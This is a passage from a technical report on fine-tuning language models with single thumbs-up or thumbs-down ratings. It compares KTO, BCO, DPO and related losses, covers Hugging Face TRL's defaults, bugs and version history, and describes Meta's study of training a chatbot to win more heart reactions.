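Developers can combine the two rules by requiring the chosen response to score at least 7. The tenancy prompt then gives no pairs, so the model learns nothing from it. Another option is APO-down, which is related to the APO-zero loss and also available in TRL. Hugging Face says it lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more, and recommends it when the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones. For the tenancy pair, it would make the response that scored 4 less likely and reduce the probability of the one that scored 2 even more.

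Annotators can also catch these cases themselves if the form allows it. Wang and colleagues let theirs mark a pair as having no valid response, and excluded those judgements from the training data. One of their examples asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses give 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season.

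### Prompts with only one rating

All of these rules need at least two rated responses to the same prompt, so they produce no pairs from a dataset with only one rating per prompt, however large it is.

Products sometimes produce a second answer, for instance when a user asks the model to try again, but this may still yield few usable pairs. Suppose a million prompts have two answers each, and users rate 1% of the answers at random. The company gets 20,000 ratings, but only about 100 prompts have ratings on both answers. If 70% of the ratings are thumbs-up, about 42 of those prompts have the one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down needed to form a pair. KTO or BCO could use all 20,000 ratings.

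Pairing a liked response to one prompt with a disliked response to a similar prompt leaves an error in DPO's subtraction whenever Z(x) differs between the prompts. The error is small if the two values are close, but similar wording doesn't guarantee this, since a small change can make an easy question hard. The two ratings also usually come from different users, so a pair may reflect only that one user was stricter.

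Moving the liked response to the other prompt makes a proper DPO pair, but the response may be wrong for that prompt. "Boil it for nine minutes" may deserve a thumbs-up when someone asks about dried spaghetti, but it would be a mistake as the chosen answer to a question about fresh spaghetti, which cooks in two or three minutes. Either version of matching also discards every rating without a close match, so unusual questions disappear from the data.

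TRL includes a loss called AOT that pairs responses without regard to their prompts. The version for unpaired data sorts the liked and disliked responses in a batch separately by implied reward, then compares the two lists rank by rank. If the liked responses have implied rewards of 5 and 1 and the disliked ones have 3 and −2, it compares 5 with 3 and 1 with −2. The aim is to move the liked responses as a group above the disliked ones. Like KTO and BCO, AOT doesn't correct for some prompts being harder than others, so it loses the main advantage of comparing responses to the same prompt.

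### Writing the missing response

A team can also generate a second response and assume that it is better than a response that got a thumbs-down, or worse than one that got a thumbs-up. The assumption is safer for a thumbs-down. If a model satisfies users 70% of the time, a new response to replace a disliked one has up to a 70% chance of being good, and probably less, because disliked responses tend to come from hard prompts. But if the first response got a thumbs-up and the new one is treated as worse, the user would have liked the rejected response too in about 70% of pairs.

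Editing the disliked answer keeps the two responses in a pair similar, but the edit may leave the error in place. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B repaired 59.5% of spoiled answers when told only that the answer was wrong, so the chosen response would still contain the original error in about 40% of pairs made this way. If the rewriting model has a recognizable style, the policy can learn to imitate that style instead of the corrections, because it appears in every chosen response and no rejected one.

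Small edits reduce this problem. If two responses are identical up to the edited phrase, the words before it have the same probabilities in both, so those probabilities cancel in the DPO loss. The loss then depends only on the edit and how it changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) tested this approach with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Annotators highlighted parts of a response, and each revision addressed one highlighted part. Pairs that differed by a single revision worked better than ordinary comparisons between two separate responses. The researchers tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data, which was APO-down for the single-revision pairs and DPO for the ordinary comparisons.

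However, training on the two kinds of pair started from different models. Before training on the edited pairs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the fully improved responses. They could not do this for the ordinary comparisons, which had no improved responses. Some of the edited pairs' advantage may come from this extra step. Making edited pairs also takes more than a thumbs-down, since editing a response requires knowing which part to change.

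### Tests that took pairs apart

Most of the evidence that single ratings can match pairs comes from experiments that began with pairs and removed some of the information. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO was secretly benefiting from having both responses to each prompt. In one test, they trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and kept only one response per prompt:

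| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO on all pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO on all responses | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO on one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

Halving the data lowered KTO's score by 3.5 points on the GSM8K maths problems and 2.7 on the BBH reasoning tasks, but KTO still scored well above DPO. This is partly because DPO helped so little in this setup, raising the GSM8K score by only 1 point and lowering the BBH score. On tests of general knowledge and programming, the four models were within 1.5 points of each other.

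A second test used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which the responses to a prompt were written independently of each other. Keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on the remaining data still did better than both the version trained with DPO on all the pairs and the official instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The lead may be partly luck, because the win rates ranged from 52.5% to 65.2%, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points, and most of them were close together.

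In the most extreme test, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses from a mixture of three comparison datasets and trained Llama-7B on the rest. KTO still beat DPO. At 90%, there was one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, and most of the undesirable responses were no longer in a pair. The researchers compensated by giving desirable responses a class weight of 13.33, which makes each mislabeled one 13 times as harmful as it would be with a weight of 1.

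How KTO compares with DPO depends on whether the model first went through supervised fine-tuning. Without it, DPO made Llama models ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept their answers at about the same length. With it, the two methods performed about equally well at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when a language model did.

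These labels all came from comparisons or GPT-4's scores rather than from live thumbs ratings, so a response was often labeled undesirable only because another response to the same prompt was better. Removing the other response from the training set doesn't remove its influence on the label. The researchers also discarded responses at random, which leaves the desirable and undesirable ones spread over the same kinds of prompts. In a product, thumbs-down ratings may cluster on tax questions, for example, and thumbs-up ratings on recipes. The experiments show that KTO can learn without pairs, but they don't test it on ratings skewed in this way.

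### A test on five-point ratings

Jung and colleagues came closer to real rated data in the 2025 version of their BCO paper. They used HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts, mostly from real users, with two responses to each. Paid annotators had scored every response for helpfulness on a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

For DPO, the researchers took the response with the higher score as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. For KTO and BCO, they used the same 14,442 responses and labeled only those with the top score of 4 as desirable. A score of 3, which means "mostly helpful", counted as undesirable. This made 38.65% of the responses desirable.

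The two routes contradicted each other in 1,639 pairs, or 22.7%. The researchers had dropped ties, so no pair could contain two responses with a 4, and the 5,582 desirable responses must belong to 5,582 different pairs. In the remaining 1,639, both responses were undesirable, as in the tenancy example. DPO trained the model to favor one response in each of these pairs, while KTO and BCO trained it to avoid both.

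BCO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models tested, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. Jung and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 and gave them standard tests. The table includes IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting to the pairs. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of another model.

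| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO on pairs | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO on pairs | 30.3 | 20.4 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO on labels | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO on labels | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO beats DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.9 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice between pairs and labels. DPO and IPO used the same pairs, yet their Arena-Hard scores for Llama differ by 9 points.

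KTO's results are hard to interpret because its settings were poor. The win-rate test used a learning rate of 0.0000002 for every method, 1/25 of what KTO's developers recommend. The paper also reports a class weight of 1.58 for the undesirable responses, which were already the majority. If this isn't a misprint, they had 2.5 times the total weight of the desirable ones, whereas KTO's developers recommend giving the desirable side at least as much weight as the undesirable side. For BCO, the researchers repeated desirable examples until the two sides were balanced.

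Jung and colleagues instead attribute KTO's weakness to the rule that keeps its reference point from going below zero. When they trained on Capybara, a set of paired conversations, KTO's reference point fell to zero early on and the policy stayed close to the reference model, while policies trained with DPO and BCO moved much further away. But a learning rate that is too low would also keep the policy close to where it started.

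Jung and colleagues also split the pairs in Capybara and UltraFeedback into single labels. BCO did about as well as DPO in most of these tests, and KTO usually did worse than both. BCO's models also wrote the longest answers. On Capybara, the Llama model averaged 417 tokens with BCO, 387 with DPO and 323 with KTO. They note that length roughly tracked performance, so the AI judge may have been favoring longer answers.

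In the HelpSteer2 test, the researchers removed tied prompts from the KTO and BCO data as well, to keep the comparison fair to DPO. This gave up one advantage of single ratings, since KTO and BCO could have used those prompts. The removed prompts held more than a quarter of the ratings in the dataset, which has roughly 10,000 prompts.

A 2026 survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, credits BCO with showing that binary labels are enough to recover the same ordering of responses as DPO. Jung and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that BCO minimizes an upper bound on the DPO loss, which isn't always the same as minimizing the loss itself. They name the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels as their main limitation, and comparisons on data originally collected as human ratings are still rare. Some newer work refines the single-rating losses instead. *Personalizing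 LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), for example, changes the BCO loss to reduce the bias from calculating a reference point on small batches.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2 also allows a more direct comparison, because its annotators both scored and compared responses. For each prompt, three to five people scored each of two responses, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, averaged the three most similar judgements for each prompt and dropped the prompts where even these three differed widely.

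In HelpSteer2, the gap between two responses' scores closely tracked the strength of the preference, with a correlation of 0.90. Bansal and colleagues found much weaker agreement, but they used different people for scoring and comparing, and had them score responses one at a time. The HelpSteer2 annotators saw both responses while scoring and compared them straight afterwards, so their scores were already partly comparisons. A user who clicks a thumb usually sees only one answer.

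Even under these favorable conditions, building pairs from scores loses some information. About 27% of the prompts had two responses with equal helpfulness scores, which give no pair. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of these ties, so a team using only the scores would miss a preference on about 12% of all prompts. For another 7.4% of all prompts, the responses had different scores but the annotators had no overall preference. These prompts make up about one in ten of the pairs that the scores would produce.

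Some preferences between equally scored responses may be weak. The form had no option for a tie between two valid responses, and the guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter one if everything else was equal. When several annotators preferred the same response, they could simply have been following this rule.

Wang and colleagues did try to train reward models on pairs built from scores. They call the early results "comparatively lackluster" but give no figures. Their published tests compare ratings with real comparisons. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as reward models and measured them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two responses higher:

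| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the preference, *m*, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

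```
weighted loss = −m · log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )
```

Ratings and weighted comparisons differ by only 0.3 points, less than the 1.2 points gained by using the strength of the preference. So the format mattered little here once training used all the information in it. A team with synthetic pairs could try the same weighting, with the gap between the scores as *m*. The soup pair of 9 over 3 would then count six times as much as a pair of 9 over 8, so the team wouldn't have to choose a minimum gap. Whether this weighting would fix the weak results from synthetic pairs is unknown.

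Training on ratings also gave the reward model a scale with a fixed meaning. Its scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a low score shows that an answer is poor even if it is the best of several. The final model trained on both kinds of data gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues then used this final model for reinforcement learning and compared the results with DPO on the comparisons:

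| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, weighted by strength | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO with the reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with the reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 |

REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, did best by far. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, and the algorithm compared each one's reward with the average of the other three. This comparison is possible even when the original data has only one rating per prompt, because a reward model trained on those ratings can score several new responses to the same prompt. A team could also pair the best and worst of these new responses and train with DPO, though any flaw in the reward model would then affect the pairs.

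The reward model had learned from both ratings and comparisons, so REINFORCE's lead over DPO doesn't show that ratings are better. The answers from REINFORCE were also about 45% longer than those from the weighted DPO model. REINFORCE still won clearly on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, but Wang and colleagues warn that the AI judge was weaker than some of the models it judged.

### When each route makes sense

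Synthetic pairs are of little use to a company that collects one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per prompt. KTO and BCO can train on all its ratings, including batches where one label is ten times as common as the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice for binary feedback, especially when it is unbalanced. If the company can afford to generate and score new responses during training, a reward model is a serious alternative.

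Pairs are more attractive when annotators have scored several responses to each prompt, because comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences between prompts. A fixed threshold can't do this, but it is safer when many of the responses are bad in absolute terms, because it never treats a poor response as a good example. A pair does so whenever its preferred response is still poor, which happened in almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 pairs even though the prompts were ordinary.

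For data that began as comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than their own method, KTO, if the comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions. They expect KTO to do better if the comparisons are noisier and more contradictory. KTO gives low weight to very improbable responses, which is a drawback on cleaner data because those responses are mostly labeled correctly.

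Their argument about contradictions concerns two responses, A and B, where a share *p* of people prefer A and the rest prefer B. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

```
π(A) / π(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)
```

If 60% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. The model can still be more likely to give B, the answer most people rejected, if the reference model favored B by a larger factor. For responses of 200 tokens, this happens if the tokens in A are on average only about 2% less probable than those in B. KTO with equal class weights keeps raising the probability of A and lowering that of B.

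The better behavior depends on why people disagree. If the 40% misread the answers or clicked carelessly, the model should follow the majority. But if they have different needs, KTO trains the model to ignore those needs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that many theories of fairness would object to this.

Contradictory preferences can also form a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such inconsistency helps explain why KTO beat DPO on UltraFeedback. But the usual UltraFeedback pairs are built from one average score per response, so the pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle or disagree about the same two responses. The scores may still be wrong, so noise remains a possible explanation for KTO's lead.

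## What the open-source libraries do with rated data

TRL has trainers for both KTO and BCO, so teams don't have to program either method themselves. Users download TRL three million times a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*. Some of the trainers' default settings are poorly suited to product ratings.

### From ratings to training examples

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* describes three fields for each rating:

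```
prompt:      "What color is the sky?"
completion:  "It is green."
label:       False
```

"Completion" is the library's word for the response. The prompt can also be a list of earlier messages, which the trainer converts to the model's text format.

The data format has no field for the original score, so the team has to apply its threshold first. If fours and fives count as good, the 10,000 ratings from the earlier example become 7,000 examples labeled True and 3,000 labeled False. TRL has one weight for all the True examples and another for all the False ones, but no weights for individual examples. To make ratings of one count for more than ratings of three, a team would have to repeat them in the data or change the code.

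The trainer also accepts comparisons and automatically splits each one into a good example and a bad one. This is risky for synthetic pairs. In the tenancy pair, the answer that scored 4 out of 10 would become a good example because the other scored 2, although a threshold of 7 would have made both bad. A team that still has the scores should use them to set the labels.

In long conversations, the trainer can cut off the entire rated response. By default, it limits each example to 1,024 tokens and removes any excess from the end, where the response is. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a response that follows 1,100 tokens of conversation, the trainer removes all of that response. If a 300-token response follows 900 tokens of conversation, the trainer removes its last 176 tokens. If the mistake was in those tokens, training lowers the probability of the remaining 124, which were fine.

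Older versions were safer in this respect. A comment in a 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *kto trainer* describes shortening the prompt first, and the response only if the example is still too long. Teams that upgrade should count how many of their examples exceed the limit. They can raise the limit or turn it off, but either change uses more memory.

### Where the mismatched responses come from

KTO estimates its reference point from prompts paired with other prompts' responses. TRL takes these responses from neighboring examples in the same batch and prepares the pairs before training starts, so the trainer has to read the data in a fixed order. If a team exports all its thumbs-up ratings first, the first 875 batches of eight contain no disliked responses. Shuffling the file beforehand avoids this.

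Shuffling also helps when several responses share a prompt. The sample data in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* for TRL 0.11.4 lists Python, C++ and Java as consecutive answers to a question about the best programming language. If the trainer pairs the question with the response from a neighboring example, it may get "C++", which is a relevant answer rather than a mismatch. The estimate would then partly measure how training has changed relevant answers instead of how far the policy has shifted in general.

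In *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, the user's code makes mismatched pairs by moving every response in the batch up by one place. In a batch of one, there is no other response to swap in, so the response stays paired with its own prompt. The estimated reference point is then that response's own implied reward, or zero if the reward is negative.

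For a liked response with a positive implied reward, the difference h − z₀ would always be zero. The value would stay at 0.5 however probable the response became, so training would keep pushing at full strength for the policy to copy it, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The push against disliked responses with negative implied rewards would still level off as usual, because KTO would compare those rewards with zero.

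TRL requires a batch of at least two examples per device for the standard KTO loss, because the loss uses a mismatched response from the same small batch. Adding devices or accumulating several small batches before each update doesn't remove this requirement.

The trainer's other loss option, the unpaired version of APO-zero, always uses zero as its baseline. It needs no mismatched pairs, so it works with a batch of one and with data in any order. Hugging Face recommends it when the desirable responses are better than what the model normally writes. Answers from the same model that recently got a thumbs-up may well meet this condition, but even the answers users liked from an older, weaker model could be worse than what the new model usually writes.

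### How to recognize a failing run

During training, TRL logs the loss, the estimated reference point (`kl`) and several averages for liked and disliked responses. The most useful are `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, which are β times the average implied reward of each group. `rewards/margins` is the difference between them. Here are some invented values for two runs with β at 0.1:

| Logged value | Healthy run | Failing run |
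|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| `rewards/rejected` | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| `rewards/margins` | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The margin is the same in both runs, although Hugging Face treats a rising margin as a sign that the model is improving. In the failing run, both liked and disliked responses have become less probable. A value of −1.0 corresponds to an implied reward of −10, which makes a typical liked response about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model. In a 200-token response, each token is about 5% less probable on average.

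Ethayarajh and colleagues associate this pattern with too high a learning rate, so the first remedy is to lower it. TRL also logs the probabilities themselves, as `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`, but these are harder to interpret because a batch of unusual responses has low probabilities whatever the model has learned. The reward values correct for this by subtracting the reference model's probabilities for the same responses.

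A `kl` value that stays at zero is another warning sign. Zero is normal at the first step, when the policy and the reference model are identical. Later it may mean that the policy is making even the mismatched responses less probable, or that the policy has hardly changed. In either case, KTO's reference point stays at zero, so KTO behaves like APO-zero.

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation for TRL 0.15.0 can cause confusion because it defines `rewards/chosen` as the policy's log-probability multiplied by β, which could never be positive. The current definition also includes the reference model.

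TRL doesn't run evaluation by default, so all these numbers describe the training data unless the team supplies a separate set of ratings and turns evaluation on. A margin that rises only on the training ratings could mean that the model is memorizing them. Hugging Face's own demonstration has this limitation. It trains Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, in about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, and presents a graph of the rising margin and one sample answer as evidence. The answer includes the false claim that Java supports .NET, a separate Microsoft platform. The demonstration has no answer from before training for comparison, so readers can't tell whether KTO improved the model.

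### Conflicting advice on settings

TRL's advice differs from the KTO paper's on three settings:

| Setting | KTO paper | TRL's current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate with β at 0.1 | Start at 0.000005 | Usually no more than 0.000001 |
| Weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable | 1:1 to 3:2 | 1:1 to 4:3 |
| Examples per step | At least 2 | At least 4 |

The gap in learning rates is the most important because Ethayarajh and colleagues call this KTO's most sensitive setting. TRL's advice is also hard to reconcile with itself. Hugging Face strongly recommends staying between 0.0000005 and 0.000005, so the top of the range is five times the limit it gives for the default β. It also warns against leaving this range, but says elsewhere on the page that training adapters typically calls for a higher rate than full fine-tuning. (Adapters are small sets of added parameters that developers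 can train while the rest of the model stays fixed.)

TRL's default has also changed. It was 0.0000005 in version 0.11.4, but Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.15.0 gives it as 0.000001 in one place and 0.0000005 in another. Version 0.12.0 came between the two, and its release notes, copied in NewReleases' *Major and breaking changes*, list "minor KTO setting changes" by Ethayarajh himself. The higher default probably came from him, in which case the conflict isn't simply between KTO's developers and Hugging Face.

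Hugging Face cites no experiment for the learning-rate limit of 0.000001. Jung and colleagues used that rate in their first comparison of KTO with BCO, which fits TRL's advice but not the KTO paper's. A team can try both rates on its own data and check whether `rewards/chosen` rises.

Hugging Face also recommends a lower learning rate when β is lower, without giving a reason. The reason is probably TRL's default optimizer, AdamW, which divides each update by the size of recent gradients. Halving β halves KTO's gradient early in training, but AdamW largely cancels this, so the policy moves about as fast as before. It also has to move twice as far before σ levels off, so it has more time to drift. AdamW also largely cancels the effect of doubling both class weights, so what matters is their ratio.

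The disagreement about that ratio has much smaller consequences. With 7,000 desirable and 3,000 undesirable examples and a desirable weight of 1, TRL's advice gives an undesirable weight between 1.75 and 2.33, while the KTO paper allows a weight as low as 1.56. At TRL's lower limit, KTO makes an answer more probable if more than 64% of its ratings are good, compared with 61% at the paper's lower limit. With both weights at TRL's default of 1, the threshold falls to 50%.

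Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best ratio was at one end of TRL's range for some data and at the other end for other data. Their tests therefore don't show that either range is better, and a team has to test the ratio on its own ratings.

The advice on batch size follows from the fact that averaging more mismatched pairs gives a more accurate estimate of the reference point. Suppose the implied rewards of these pairs have a standard deviation of 10. The average of two then has a typical error of 7.1, and the average of four has a typical error of 5. For a liked response whose implied reward is 20 above the true reference point, an error of 7.1 makes the push either 56% or 161% of what it should be, depending on the direction of the error. An error of 5 makes it 67% or 142%, so the estimate is still rough with four examples. Errors matter less for responses near the reference point.

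This may be why replacing the estimate with a constant zero only modestly hurt results in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. But those tests didn't compare batch sizes, and Hugging Face cites no tests that did.

Hugging Face also recommends an effective batch size (the number of examples that contribute to one update) of between 16 and 128. In version 0.11.4, the recommendation was 8 to 32. TRL's default is eight examples per device with no accumulation, so training on a single processor gives an effective batch size of eight, half the recommended minimum. Accumulating two batches before each update would raise it to 16.

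### Training with only one label

Some products collect only one kind of rating, such as likes from a heart button or complaints from a form for reporting bad answers. TRL's documentation for version 0.11.4 required at least one example of each label. The current documentation recommends having both. It also says that some users have successfully trained on only desirable or only undesirable data, but doesn't name them or give any results.

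Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on liked responses alone and found little advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. A team that has only liked responses therefore has little to gain from KTO's added complexity.

Training on disliked responses alone has much less support, and Hugging Face advises a conservative learning rate for it. Every update lowers the probability of some text, but nothing in the data determines which text becomes more probable. Most of a disliked answer is also ordinary language. If an answer about tax gives one wrong figure, training also lowers the probability of the correct sentences around it, and there are no liked answers to raise it again. KTO's updates eventually weaken, which limits the damage, but a high learning rate can do a lot of harm before then.

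### TRL's BCO trainer

The BCO trainer uses the same rated data, but Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* lists it as an experimental feature of TRL. Such features may change or disappear in any release without notice, according to Hugging Face's *TRL*.

BCO doesn't use mismatched pairs, and its trainer shuffles the data by default. Its default learning rate is 0.0000005, half the KTO trainer's. The trainer has no settings for class weights, so a team with 7,000 liked responses and 3,000 disliked ones would have to balance the data, for instance by repeating disliked examples.

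Hugging Face's BCO trainer still offers a correction for liked and disliked answers that come from different kinds of prompts. Jung and colleagues left this correction out of their 2025 definition of BCO. Hugging Face recommends it when the two sets of prompts differ a lot.

To use the correction, a team has to supply its own text-embedding model. TRL then estimates the weights from a sample of prompts (1,024 by default) and limits each weight to between 0.5 and 10.

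The lower limit weakens the correction. In the earlier example, the 80 disliked tax answers each needed a weight of 0.25 to match the total weight of the 20 liked ones. With a minimum of 0.5, their total weight is 40, twice what the theory requires, though this also leaves the model with more evidence about tax questions, which it answers badly. A team can lower the limit, but Hugging Face reports no test of the default.

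### Version history

TRL first implemented KTO as a loss in its DPO trainer (NewReleases, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*). That trainer takes pairs, so it didn't help teams that had only ratings of single responses. A separate KTO trainer arrived in version 0.8.0 (NewReleases, *New Trainer*). BCO also started as an extra loss, inside the KTO trainer (NewReleases, *pypi trl 0.9.3*).

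Version 0.10.1 introduced a new way of creating mismatched pairs, so results from earlier versions may rest on a different estimate of the reference point. NewReleases lists this change but doesn't describe its effect. It also lists the addition of APO-zero in version 0.11.0.

By December 2025, Hugging Face had moved the KTO trainer to the experimental part of the library (Hugging Face, *Releases*). The documentation dates the move to version 1.0, which came out on March 30, 2026 (von Werra, *trl 1.0.0*, 2026). The two accounts may describe different stages of the move. The earlier release notes mention new warnings for trainers that had moved, so old scripts probably kept working until version 1.0.

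Hugging Face planned to return KTO to the stable library, and the move did not reflect a judgment of KTO as a training method. Its *KTO Trainer* documentation for version 1.5.1, from June 2026, called the return a high priority but warned that the trainer might change at any time. The code first had to be reorganized to match TRL's main trainers. Albert Villanova del Moral did this work, and by August 2026 Hugging Face listed KTO among the main trainers in version 1.11.0. BCO's trainer was still experimental in July 2026.

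A script that loads the KTO trainer may need a different import line depending on the version. Changes in behavior, such as the new rule for cutting long examples, are easier to miss because the script still runs.

### Bugs and reports from users

Several early bugs affected training or the numbers teams use to monitor it. NewReleases covers two versions from 2024, 0.8.2 (in *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*) and 0.12.0.

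| Problem in the KTO trainer | Fixed in |
|---|---|
| Training could hang, and there were errors in mixing examples and reporting metrics | 0.8.2 |
| Empty prompts caused errors in processing the text | 0.12.0 |
| The log contained a wrong value for the model's raw outputs (logits) | 0.12.0 |
| The trainer assumed that every model uses a start-of-text token | 0.12.0 |
| The setting for balancing mixture-of-experts models had no effect | 0.12.0 |

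The last bug was probably the hardest to notice. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Developers can add a second loss that spreads the work evenly among the sub-networks. Because of the bug, the weight of this loss was always zero, so a team could turn balancing on and still train without it. The BCO trainer had the same bug. This matters when comparing results on such models from before version 0.12.0.

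A training log can look strange even when the code has no bug. The user who posted the forum question had written a minimal version of KTO, trained GPT-2 with it on a version of UltraFeedback, and asked for help because the loss and rewards kept fluctuating. Some fluctuation is normal with small batches, because each contains different responses and a different mix of labels, so averages over many batches are more informative. The loss starts at 0.5 when both class weights are 1, and at another value when they are not, so teams can't compare losses between runs with different weights.

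### Other libraries

Other libraries, including Axolotl and Unsloth, are built directly on TRL's trainers, according to Hugging Face. It acknowledges that renaming a setting or changing a default in TRL used to break them immediately. An Axolotl user who gets an unexpected result may therefore need to check the TRL version as well as Axolotl's own settings.

Oumi, another training library, uses the same three fields as TRL and marks its KTO data format as experimental. Its users write a function that loads their ratings, and can add a second function that converts each record to the standard form. A team could apply its threshold in the second function. HALOs, the KTO paper's code library, also leaves this conversion to the user.

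Ludwig lets users select KTO or DPO with one line in a configuration file and start training with the same command they use for ordinary fine-tuning. Switching between the two methods also requires changing the data, because Ludwig's DPO trainer expects a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt.

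## What companies report from training on ratings

The libraries make KTO easy to run, but companies that publish results from live feedback have mostly used the feedback in other ways. Some train a classifier on it, and others use it to pick fine-tuning examples or find faults. Han and colleagues' 2025 study of the Meta AI chatbot gives the fullest account, covering one kind of rating from users' clicks to a live test of the trained models.

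### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a message to pick a reaction, such as a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared the feedback people gave on their first day with whether those people were still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day.

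| First-day feedback | Odds ratio for staying, per 10-point rise in the feedback ratio |
|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

The odds of staying are the share of users who stay divided by the share who leave. If 40% of users normally stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to about 42% staying. These are correlations, so they don't show that better answers make people return. Someone who already likes the chatbot may give more hearts and come back more often.

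Hearts had the strongest positive link, but thumbs-down ratings were about as informative in the other direction, since 1/0.93 is also about 1.08. The researchers preferred hearts partly because users tended to give them to encouraging, positive responses. This choice strongly influenced what the model later learned.

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations, and people often used them as a friendly way to end a conversation.

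### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues built a training set of one million responses, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Responses with a heart got the label 1 and made up 10% of the set. Responses without one got the label 0, so a missing heart was treated as a negative rating.

Raising the share of training responses with a heart from 0.1% to 10% inflates the classifier's predictions. It is trained on nine responses without a heart for every one with a heart, when the real ratio is 999 to one, so it overestimates the odds of a heart by a factor of about 111. A response with a 0.1% chance of getting a heart gets a prediction of about 10%. The inflation doesn't change which response scores higher, so the predictions can still be used to rank responses.

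The classifier was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a new output layer. In tests on later conversations, its AUROC was 0.85. Given one random response with a heart and one without, it would score the first higher 85% of the time. But the two responses would usually come from different conversations, and the classifier could often get the order right just by recognizing a friendly chat. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

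The researchers also tested whether a classifier trained on single labels can rank two answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, kept one response from each pair, and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The classifier was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank with more data and was marginal above 100,000 examples. As in most tests of KTO, the labels came from comparisons, so the test did not cover the main problem with live ratings, which is that users decide when to react.

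A more practical test used ten earlier versions of Meta's model. The classifier scored each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten had been trained to score well on the classifier, so the result doesn't show how reliable the score is for models trained to raise it.

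### Training for more hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At each step the model wrote four responses to a prompt, a reward model chose the best, and training made that response more likely. A KL penalty limited how far the trained model could move from the original. Each run used 256 H100 processors for one to two days.

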